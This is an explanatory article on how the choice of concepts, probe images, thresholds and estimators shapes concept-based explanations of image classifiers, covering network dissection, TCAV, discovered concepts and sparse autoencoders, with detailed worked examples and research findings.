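# How the choice of concepts and probe data shapes concept-based explanations of vision models, and what this means for diagnosing language-model incidents

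## What a concept-based explanation is and what the investigator supplies

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned in terms of properties that people have words for. An explanation might be that one part of an image classifier responds to lamps, or that stripes count towards the answer "zebra". The network contains only numbers, so a person has to connect the numbers to the words. To do this, the person supplies a list of words, pictures that illustrate each word, and other pictures to compare them with. Different material can produce a different explanation of the same network. Researchers have measured this effect mostly on image classifiers, but it also matters for language models, because an engineer may use closely related tools to find out why a deployed chatbot misbehaved.

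### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each category it has learned. The category with the highest score is its prediction. The classifier computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the one before. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resort or airfield. It has 13 convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the picture, followed by three layers that combine the results. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, called units. Each unit outputs a coarse map of numbers, which are high in the regions of the picture that match the filter's pattern. The numbers that a unit or a whole layer produces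 for a given picture are its activations.

The patterns emerge as training adjusts the network to classify more scenes correctly, without anyone choosing them. Bau and colleagues found a unit that responded to airplanes, although the training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes. On a separate collection of photographs, a simple cut-off on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

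A common way to explain a single prediction is a heatmap, which colours each pixel according to its influence on the score. Heatmaps show where the influential pixels are, but not what the network recognised there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. Heatmaps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body. When Achtibat and colleagues traced the prediction back through individual units, they found that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage.

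A heatmap also covers only one picture. To learn what matters for "zebra" in general, a person has to look through zebra pictures one at a time, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Heatmaps give them no way to ask about stripes in particular.

### The shared recipe

Concept-based methods explain a model's numbers in words. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that these methods share, though their mathematics differs. The investigator runs a trained model on images in which people have marked the concepts, sometimes down to the outline of each bed or lamp, and looks for agreement between the model's numbers and the people's labels. This collection of images is usually called the probe dataset. It is typically not the data that the model was trained on,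 because few image collections come with concept labels.

The subject of the explanation depends on which of the model's numbers are compared with the concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) explains single units. It compares each unit's activation map with the outlines of 1,197 concepts and names the unit after the concept that overlaps best.

A network may, however, spread a concept over many units, so Kim and colleagues look for a direction in a layer. If a layer outputs 512 numbers for a picture, those numbers locate the picture as a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the direction from pictures without stripes towards pictures with stripes can stand for "striped". Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), then counts the zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra score, so the result describes the class as a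 whole. Another approach is to compare the network's final predictions with the labels, without examining the inside of the network.

### What goes into "bedroom"

Ramaswamy and colleagues open with an example of this last kind. A scene classifier has predicted "bedroom", and the explanation is a list of 37 objects with weights. A bed has a weight of +4.2, a windowpane +0.8 and a cushion +0.4, while a coffee table has −1.5 and a sofa −1.3. A picture's score is the sum of the weights of the objects in it. A room with a bed, a windowpane and a cushion scores 5.4, and adding a coffee table and a sofa lowers the score to 2.6. The weights come from a statistical fit that predicts the model's answers from people's object labels. Most look sensible, though sky seems oddly high on the list at +1.3.

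The investigator supplied everything on this list except the classifier's answers, beginning with the concept set, which determines the concepts that the explanation may mention. "Bed" could receive a weight of 4.2 only because the investigator had included it. Without it, a new fit would probably shift the credit to things that tend to surround beds, such as cushions and blinds. If the classifier responded to soft lighting or quilted cloth, an explanation limited to objects would still credit objects. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in *Network Dissection*, noting that a unit that detects something missing from their image collection will score poorly, even if a person can clearly see the pattern.

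The investigator also supplies the images that illustrate the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared two image collections. Bedroom pictures in one tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in the other show whole rooms. Explanations of the same classifier listed different concepts depending on which collection was used.

The negative weights come from the counterexamples, the images that serve as contrast. A coffee table lowers the bedroom total because it makes the room more likely to be a living room, but only if the comparison includes living rooms. If bedrooms were compared only with beaches and motorways, a coffee table would probably count in favour of a bedroom. In TCAV the investigator picks the contrast images directly, usually at random.

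Explanations of units and directions require the investigator to choose a layer, while the bedroom list does not, because it works from final predictions. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that colours and textures dominate the early layers and that more detectors for objects and their parts appear in the later ones. A search for "bed" in an early layer could therefore find nothing, even if the network detects beds in a later layer.

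Finally, the investigator has to decide how strong a match must be to count. Network dissection uses a minimum overlap, and TCAV uses a significance test over repeated runs. Fits like the bedroom one use a penalty that pushes weak weights to zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted that penalty to produce lists of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts for the same kind of prediction, so the length of such a list depends on the penalty as well as the classifier.

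Kim and colleagues present much of this freedom as an advantage, with some reason, because a doctor or a fairness auditor can test a concept that the model's designers never labelled, without retraining the model. In some of their experiments, they defined a concept with 30 pictures from a search engine. But this freedom also means that two careful people can ask the same question about the same network and get different answers.

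### Encoded and used

A concept is *encoded* if someone can detect it from the network's activations, and *used* if changing it changes the network's output. For example, a bedroom classifier might encode telephones, so that someone could tell from its activations whether an image contains one, but still give the same output if the telephone were removed.

Agreement with concept labels cannot show that a network uses a concept, because it is measured by observing the network without changing anything. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) give the hypothetical example of a classifier trained on images in which cars and bicycles often appear together, but which has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on the cars. Removing the cars from an image would barely change its bicycle score, yet a method that looks for whatever accompanies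 the answer "bicycle" would still list cars.

Goyal and colleagues also built a small example of the problem, in which a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the maximum. This is a little surprising, because TCAV measures how a small change inside the network affects its output, not just correlation. They suggest that the high score was probably due to the strong link between colour and class.

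The same gap appears with text. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs so that tense could not help. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' activations. For one network, the classifier was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word representations the network started with. When a similar network started with random ones, accuracy fell to about 61%. These networks were small by present standards, but a larger network has, if anything, more room for information its task does not need.

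Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained simple classifiers on a vision network's activations to detect 148 concepts, such as "horse", and collected the pictures that each one wrongly labelled as its concept. They then trained a second set of classifiers on those pictures, so the second "horse" classifier was trained without any pictures of horses. The second set still recognised the real concepts 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first set and 50% for chance. A classifier's agreement with the label "horse" therefore shows that the activations encode something that occurs with horses, which could be the horse itself or, for example, a paddock.

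Showing that a network uses particular units requires an intervention. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four switched off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. With the top 20 off, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 scenes hardly changed. So the network uses these units, but the evidence that one of them detects "snow" is still its match with the labels.

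Published methods have been slow to adopt the distinction. *VisionLogic* (2025), a method for checking concepts by intervention, starts from the criticism that concept-based explanations of vision models often rely on correlational evidence.

### Supplied and discovered concepts

One way to choose concepts is to derive them from the network's own activations. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that methods with a supplied list only "respond to the user's queries", and people may query the wrong things. Their method starts with about 50 pictures of one class. It cuts each picture into segments of several sizes, runs the segments through the network and groups those with similar activations. Each group is a candidate concept, which then gets a TCAV score. For basketball pictures, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead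 of the ball. An investigator supplying a list would have had to think of jerseys to test them. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48.

The images still limit which concepts the method can find. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments form a group. The method treats grass that appears in only one picture as an outlier and discards it. This is reasonable for describing police vans in general, but awkward for explaining one strange error that a patch of grass may have caused. People still have to name the groups. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants for a one-word description, on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

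A newer tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder on the same image data several times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from different runs as closely as possible and found an average similarity of around 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half the concepts survive from one run to the next, although the average would be the same if every direction had tilted by 60 degrees. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes their proposed remedy, attributing its apparent stability to runs that shared a starting point, but agrees that ordinary sparse autoencoders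 are unstable.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested how well explanations built from discovered concepts reproduce a model's outputs. Many of the visually convincing ones reproduced them poorly.

### Searching for the cause of a failure

This becomes pressing after something has gone wrong, when the investigator is looking for an unknown cause. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

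They deliberately built such networks by planting a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a network as defective only if adding the planted signal to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. TCAV revealed the reliance on the tag or the stripes when they tested for those concepts. When they tested only the ordinary clinical concepts, they could not statistically distinguish the defective network's scores from those of a sound one. TCAV did not detect the blur even when they tested for it. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, but the engineer would still see unremarkable scores, and she can find the tag only if she has already thought to test for it.

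Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who saw TCAV results for a defective classifier gave it a median rating of 3 without a warning about spurious signals and 2 with one. They were the only group to reject the classifier, and they did so only when warned. The warning also lowered the TCAV group's median for a sound classifier from 4 to 3, so part of the effect may have been general suspicion.

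## Network dissection: how a unit gets its label

In network dissection, an investigator names a unit after the concept whose outlines in the images best overlap the regions where the unit is most active. The network needs no further training, but the images and labels affect almost every step, starting with the list of possible names.

### Broden

Bau and colleagues built the Broden image collection by merging five existing datasets. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context added more objects, Pascal-Part added more parts, OpenSurfaces supplied materials and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Broden has about 60,000 images and covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts add up to 1,376, more than the stated total of 1,197 concepts, presumably because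 some words belong to more than one category.

When Bau and colleagues merged the labels, they combined synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for a car) and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" therefore counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". A unit that responded only to left legs could at best get the label "leg".

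Most labels mark outlined regions of a picture, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. The number of pictures per label also varies widely. The average scene label applies to 38 pictures, the average object label to 491, and the average colour label to 59,250, nearly the whole collection.

### From activation map to label

The first step is to decide which values in a unit's activation map count as high. Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each unit, so that its activation exceeds the threshold at 0.5% of all map locations in Broden. In the last convolutional layer of the 365-scene classifier, each unit's map has 14 × 14 = 196 locations. Across 60,000 pictures, that is nearly 12 million locations. About 59,000 of them count as high, an average of about one per picture.

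The threshold therefore depends on the pictures as well as the network. If someone added thousands of pictures of lamps to Broden, the threshold of a lamp unit would rise, and some fainter responses to lamps would stop counting. A unit that responds strongly to nothing in Broden still has a top 0.5% of responses, which the program tries to label.

The program next enlarges the map to the size of the labelled picture, filling in values between the original points, and keeps the region above the threshold. It compares this region, M, with the region L that people have labelled with a concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

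IoU = (total area where M and L overlap) / (total area covered by M or L or both)

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, lamps cover 300 and the two regions share 60. Together they cover 340 pixels, so the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. The program adds up the shared and combined areas over many pictures before dividing. If the unit is also active in pictures without lamps, the denominator grows and the score falls.

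The totals include only pictures with at least one label from the concept's category, because many pictures lack some kinds of label. For example, texture labels come only from the texture collection, so a unit's response to a striped sofa in an ADE picture doesn't affect its score for "striped". The unit's scores for "striped" and "sofa" thus come from different sets of pictures, yet the method compares them to choose the unit's label.

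Finally, the program labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for the concept. They ignore the unit's other concepts, even those that also score above 0.04. To describe a whole layer, they count the different concepts its units detect and call this the number of *unique detectors*.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is missing from Broden and so can never be a unit's label. They also mention a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, which might overlap too little with "chair" to get that label. Other units get a label that is close but odd, such as one that people described as "horizontal lines" but the method labeled "crosswalk".

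### The ceiling on IoU

Because each unit is active on such a small area, many concepts cannot reach a high IoU. Suppose a unit is active on a share *q* of the total picture area and a concept covers a share *p*. Their overlap cannot be larger than the smaller share, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so:

highest possible IoU = smaller of *p* and *q* / larger of *p* and *q*

If *q* is 0.5%, a concept that covers 5% of the area can reach an IoU of at most 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on it. Concepts that cover more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% cannot reach the 0.04 cut-off. The cut-off is also much stricter for some concepts than for others. The last column below shows how much of the unit's active area must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

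| Area covered by the concept | Highest possible IoU | Active area that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 |

These figures assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the area of the pictures used in the score. The threshold ensures this only for Broden as a whole, and enlarging the map can change the share somewhat. The assumption is nearly right for colours, since almost every picture has colour labels. Eleven colours share all the pixels, about 9% each on average, so the most common ones probably cover more than 12.5% and cannot become labels.

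The assumption can be far off for textures. Broden has 47 textures with an average of 140 pictures each, and these pictures make up roughly a tenth of the dataset. A unit active only on those pictures would cover about 5% of their area, ten times the assumed share. Its highest possible IoU with a texture that fills 2% of that area would be 0.4 instead of 0.25.

Zhou and colleagues tried activation thresholds from 0.25% to 4% and found that looser ones gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold "brown" was the best match for both. Looser thresholds favour concepts that cover more area. With no threshold at all, every unit would be active everywhere, its IoU with each concept would equal the fraction of the total area that the concept covers, and every unit would be labelled with the largest concept.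 Zhou and colleagues sensibly prefer 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts, but the investigator's choice of threshold still partly determines the size of the concept a unit is said to detect.

In their 2020 version, Bau and colleagues loosened the activation threshold to 1% and kept the cut-off at 0.04, so a concept can cover up to 25% of the area before the cut-off excludes it. They also replaced the human-drawn outlines with outlines from a segmentation network, a model that marks where things are in a picture, and extended the list to 1,825 concepts. The segmentation network's average IoU was only 23.4% for objects, so errors in its outlines may also affect a unit's score.

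### What human raters thought of the labels

In 2017 Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the unit labels for a scene-recognition version of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a word or phrase described most of them. They did not know whether the phrase came from network dissection or from people in an earlier study. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human description.

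| Convolutional layer | Units in the test | Human descriptions accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels came closest to the human ones in the last layer, but even there raters rejected nearly three in ten. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of that layer's automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, compared with 90% and 96% for the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the low score in the first layer to Broden, whose colours and textures described only a minority of the units well. That score is probably due more to the list of words than to the network.

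The test also left out units that people could not describe, 62 of the 256 in the last layer, so the 71% does not apply to the whole layer. The raters saw only pictures on which the unit was highly active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary unit that is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" is the right label, but a rater who saw only the three active pictures would accept "animal" just as readily. IoU separates the two labels, with a score of 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", because it also counts the animals that the unit missed.

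### The rotation test

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, almost any pattern of activity might match something. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They treated the 256 activations at each location as coordinates and rotated the axes at random, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, and if the next layer reversed it, the network would make the same predictions.

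The mixtures produced 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations. It reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without rotation, so the mixtures were about as useful for the task as the original units.

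This is good evidence that most of the labels did not arise just because the concept list was long, since the program tested the mixtures against the same concepts with the same cut-off. It is weaker evidence about any particular label, because the mixtures still produced about a fifth as many unique detectors as the single units did. It also does not show that single units match concepts best. Bau and colleagues compared them with random directions, and a direction chosen to match "striped" might do better than any one unit.

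The result also depends on how the network is built. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on ResNet-50, a later image classifier, and again found fewer interpretable units after rotation. They then retrained the network without the ReLU at the output of each block. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero separately for each unit, so it treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. Without it, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable units. In ConvNeXt, another network without a ReLU at that point, rotation increased the number. Both networks had far fewer interpretable units than the original ResNet-50 before rotation. Still, an investigator cannot assume that a network's original units are more interpretable than rotated ones.

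### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the IoU cut-off "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He notes that even their best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units reach the cut-off for any concept, and about three quarters of Broden's concepts match no unit.

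Part of this criticism misreads IoU as a percentage of agreement. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the area and a concept covers 5%, their IoU is only 0.1 even when every active pixel lies on the concept. If the unit's active pixels were placed at random, its expected IoU with any concept would be less than 0.005, so the 0.04 threshold is at least eight times the chance level. But Freiesleben has a point about small concepts. If lamps cover 0.5% of the area, a unit can pass as a lamp detector with 92% of its active area outside lamps.

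Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, checked 49 units from three networks that network dissection had labelled "bus". They ran the networks on 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including 300 from its three bus categories. For every unit, at most 60 of the 100 pictures that activated it most showed buses. For the units with an IoU of about 0.04, between 0 and 12 did. Units with a higher IoU did not always have more buses in their top 100. One unit with an IoU of 0.11 had none, while another in the same network with an IoU of 0.08 had 58.

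These units were somewhat selective for buses. A random 100 pictures would contain an average of 0.3 bus pictures, and the units' average activation was higher for buses than for other pictures. The test may also be a little too strict, because each ImageNet picture has only one category and a fire engine looks a lot like a bus. Even so, many of the units seem to respond to something that buses share with other things, which the label "bus" obscures.

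A unit with a low IoU can also be good at detecting its concept. The airplane unit in Bau and colleagues' 2020 study had an IoU of 9.0%, but it was good at telling airplanes from other objects. A unit may respond reliably to some part of an airplane without its active region covering the whole airplane.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to using IoU both to choose a label and to measure how good it is. They suggest a second measure, the share of a concept's pictures in which the unit's activity overlaps the concept at all. For each unit in the last layer of a small ResNet, they measured the network's accuracy on pictures in which the unit was active and its concept was present. Across units, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with their measure but only 0.04 with IoU. However, their measure ignores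 activity on pictures without the concept, so it cannot replace IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues found that only five of 18 measures, including IoU, passed two basic tests of whether a score drops when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. The formula therefore seems sound, and the cut-off is the weaker part of the method.

Bau and colleagues said in 2017 that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not how the networks rank. This is a reasonable defence of their main use of the method, comparing networks. They found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favour larger networks. But a stable ranking does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit detects buses, because that unit may count as a detector at a cut-off of 0.04 and not at 0.05.

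Freiesleben's other objection applies at any cut-off. In his view, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing the unit takes away the concept's role in the prediction. IoU is evidence only for the first condition, because a network can encode a concept without using it.

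## TCAV: how example images become a direction and a score

TCAV, unlike network dissection, tests how a network's output responds to small changes in its activations. It produces a score between 0 and 1 for one concept, one class and one layer. The score depends on how the investigator turns example images into a direction.

### From images to a direction

To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", an investigator runs pictures of striped things and a set of counterexamples through the trained network and records the activations of one layer. A layer can have very many activations. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) count 100,352 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

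She then fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. For a picture with activations *a*, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives *w · a + b*. If the total is above zero, the answer is "striped". The points where the total is exactly zero form a flat boundary between the two sets, and the list of weights *w* points straight out from that boundary, towards the striped pictures. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector (CAV):

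v = w / (length of w)

When 60 pictures are points in 100,352 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of them, even random ones, so the investigator has to check the classifier on new pictures. Kim and colleagues held back a test set one third the size of the training set and used the classifier's accuracy on it to estimate how well a layer encodes the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept because accuracy stayed high above that number in the three networks they checked.

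### From a direction to a score

The investigator now takes a zebra picture and moves its activations a tiny distance ε along the CAV. The later layers turn the activations *a* into a zebra score, *h(a)*. The *directional derivative* measures how fast that score changes:

S = limit of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the zebra score changes with each activation, so a computer can get S from one multiplication and sum without actually moving anything. The investigator repeats this for every zebra picture and counts the positive results:

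TCAV score = number of zebra pictures with S > 0 / number of zebra pictures

This invented example uses five zebra pictures and a layer of only two units. The CAV is (0.6, 0.8). For picture A, S is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The last column repeats the calculation with a CAV about 3.5 degrees away from the original.

| Zebra picture | Gradient of the zebra score | S for CAV (0.6, 0.8) | S for CAV (0.55, 0.835) |
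|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| B | (1, −0.7) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| E | (3, 0.5) | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

A TCAV score near 1 means a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nearly all zebra pictures, a TCAV score near 0 means it does so for almost none, and 0.5 usually means no clear influence. The TCAV score does not measure how strong the influence is. Picture B counts as much as picture E, although its derivative is 55 times smaller, and a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture would score 1.0.

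Counting signs also makes the score unstable for weak concepts. In the example, a slight turn of the CAV barely changed the derivatives but lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.6. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out that more example images do not necessarily help. The CAV becomes more stable as the number of images grows, but if a derivative is close to zero, even a tiny error in the CAV can flip its sign. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half. With a moderately steep curve (α = 1 in their formula), the two CAVs in the table would score 0.73 and 0.72.

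### What the direction depends on

The same example images can produce different CAVs, because there are several ways to fit a linear classifier. The original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). This classifier looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side. A related classifier, the linear discriminant, has a simple formula that shows what goes into the direction:

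w is proportional to Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the average activation of the concept images, μ₀ is the average for the counterexamples, and Σ is the covariance, a table of how much the activations vary within each set and how much they vary together. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why the formula also gives a rough idea of the direction a support vector machine finds. A support vector machine gives the same direction as a linear discriminant fitted only to the images that determine the boundary, and in a layer with very many dimensions, most of the images help determine it.

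Because of the covariance, image features unrelated to the concept can change the direction. Suppose that stripes raise unit 1 by 1 on average and leave unit 2 alone, while bright light raises unit 1 and lowers unit 2. If each unit has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.8, the difference between the averages is (1, 0), but the linear discriminant gives (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees away. The weight on unit 2 helps the classifier recognise stripes because adding unit 2 cancels much of the effect of the light, but the resulting direction no longer matches how stripes change the activations.

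Suppose the zebra score depends only on unit 2. Stripes then have no effect on it, and the derivative along (1, 0) is zero. The derivative along the discriminant's direction is about 0.62 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.0. An investigator would conclude that stripes matter a great deal for "zebra", when the network is responding to dim light.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such an unrelated influence a distractor and propose turning the fit around. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, whereas their method predicts each activation from the label. With yes-or-no labels, the answer is simply the difference of the averages:

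v is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀

They call this a pattern-CAV. Earlier work had used the difference of means, and the FastCAV method of Schmalwasser and colleagues gives the same direction by subtracting the average of all the images from the average of the concept images. This direction doesn't depend on covariance, so lighting that varies in the same way in both sets averages out.

The difference of means also keeps other influences that differ between the two sets. If most of the striped pictures were taken outdoors and most of the random ones indoors, the direction would include "outdoors" as well as "striped". *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general problem with CAVs, whose scores include the influence of correlated concepts. For example, Kim and colleagues made a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were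 all pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits and ties.

### How the estimators compare

Pahde and colleagues tested the two approaches on networks where they could work out a concept's true direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another collection. They also generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single part, such as the beak or wings. They could then compare the activations for the same picture with and without the concept.

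In all 13 convolutional layers of the network tested, and for all three collections, the pattern-CAV pointed closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's CAV did. The support vector machine was better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The comparison of directions somewhat favours the pattern-CAV, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations. Still, TCAV needs the true direction, because the derivative is supposed to show what adding the concept would do.

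The choice between pattern-CAVs and classifier-based CAVs also affected the TCAV scores. For the cartoon birds, the network had to rely on the part that defined the species, so the score should have been as far as possible from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs produced such scores in all three networks that Pahde and colleagues tested, but classifier-based CAVs did so in only one.

They also used the CAVs to retrain networks, penalizing responses to the unwanted concept. In one network, 62% of the relevance in the heatmaps originally fell on the timestamp. Retraining reduced this to 55% with the support vector machine's CAV and to 26% with the pattern-CAV. In ResNet-18, the share hardly changed with either CAV. Retraining ResNet-18 with the pattern-CAV raised its accuracy on pictures with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%. With the support vector machine's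 CAV, accuracy on pictures with a timestamp rose to 59%.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found less of a difference in ordinary use. They compared FastCAV with support vector machines on seven large image classifiers, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. The two methods' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. FastCAV recognised concepts slightly better in six of the seven networks, contrary to what Pahde and colleagues found. The reason may be that a support vector machine needs more than 120 images to use its extra flexibility.

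The two methods' TCAV scores led to similar conclusions. For ladybirds, both methods ranked polka dots highest in the earlier layers and found that stripes mattered in later layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the network was responding to blades of grass. They had no true direction to compare with, so the agreement between the methods does not show that either is right.

Pahde and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to the task, which seems right. A classifier's CAV is often better for detecting whether a concept is present, while a difference of means is often better for testing how the output responds to the concept.

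### Relative CAVs

An investigator can also replace the random counterexamples with pictures of another concept. Kim and colleagues call the result a *relative CAV*. They suggest it for related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs tend to point in similar directions. To compare stripes, dots and meshes, they contrast each texture with a combined set of the other two.

This changes the question from "do stripes matter?" to "do stripes matter more than dots?" If we compute directions as differences of means, with random images as counterexamples, the direction for stripes is μ(stripes) − μ(random) and the direction for dots is μ(dots) − μ(random). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the random images and leaves the relative direction, μ(stripes) − μ(dots). So if the directions are not scaled to length 1, the derivative along the relative direction is the derivative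 for stripes minus the derivative for dots.

A concept can therefore get a high relative score even if it lowers the output. If a step towards stripes changes the zebra output at a rate of −0.2 and a step towards dots changes it at −0.9, the relative derivative is +0.7. If this holds for every zebra picture, the relative TCAV score for stripes is 1.0, even though a step towards stripes lowers the zebra output. Swapping the two concepts gives dots a score of 0.

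Some recent methods make this kind of comparison by default. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) automatically cut concepts such as "yellow beak" out of pictures and contrast each one with cut-outs of other concepts. They use the difference of means because they consider classifiers too sensitive to the choice of samples and to outliers. Readers of their results would need to know what the other concepts were.

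### Stripes, dumbbells and eye disease

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were unsurprising. Red was important for fire engines, huskies for dog sleds and stripes for zebras. Other results suggested social biases in the networks, such as the importance of the concept "female" for aprons. Textures influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while race influenced the ping-pong ball score more strongly in layers closer to the output.

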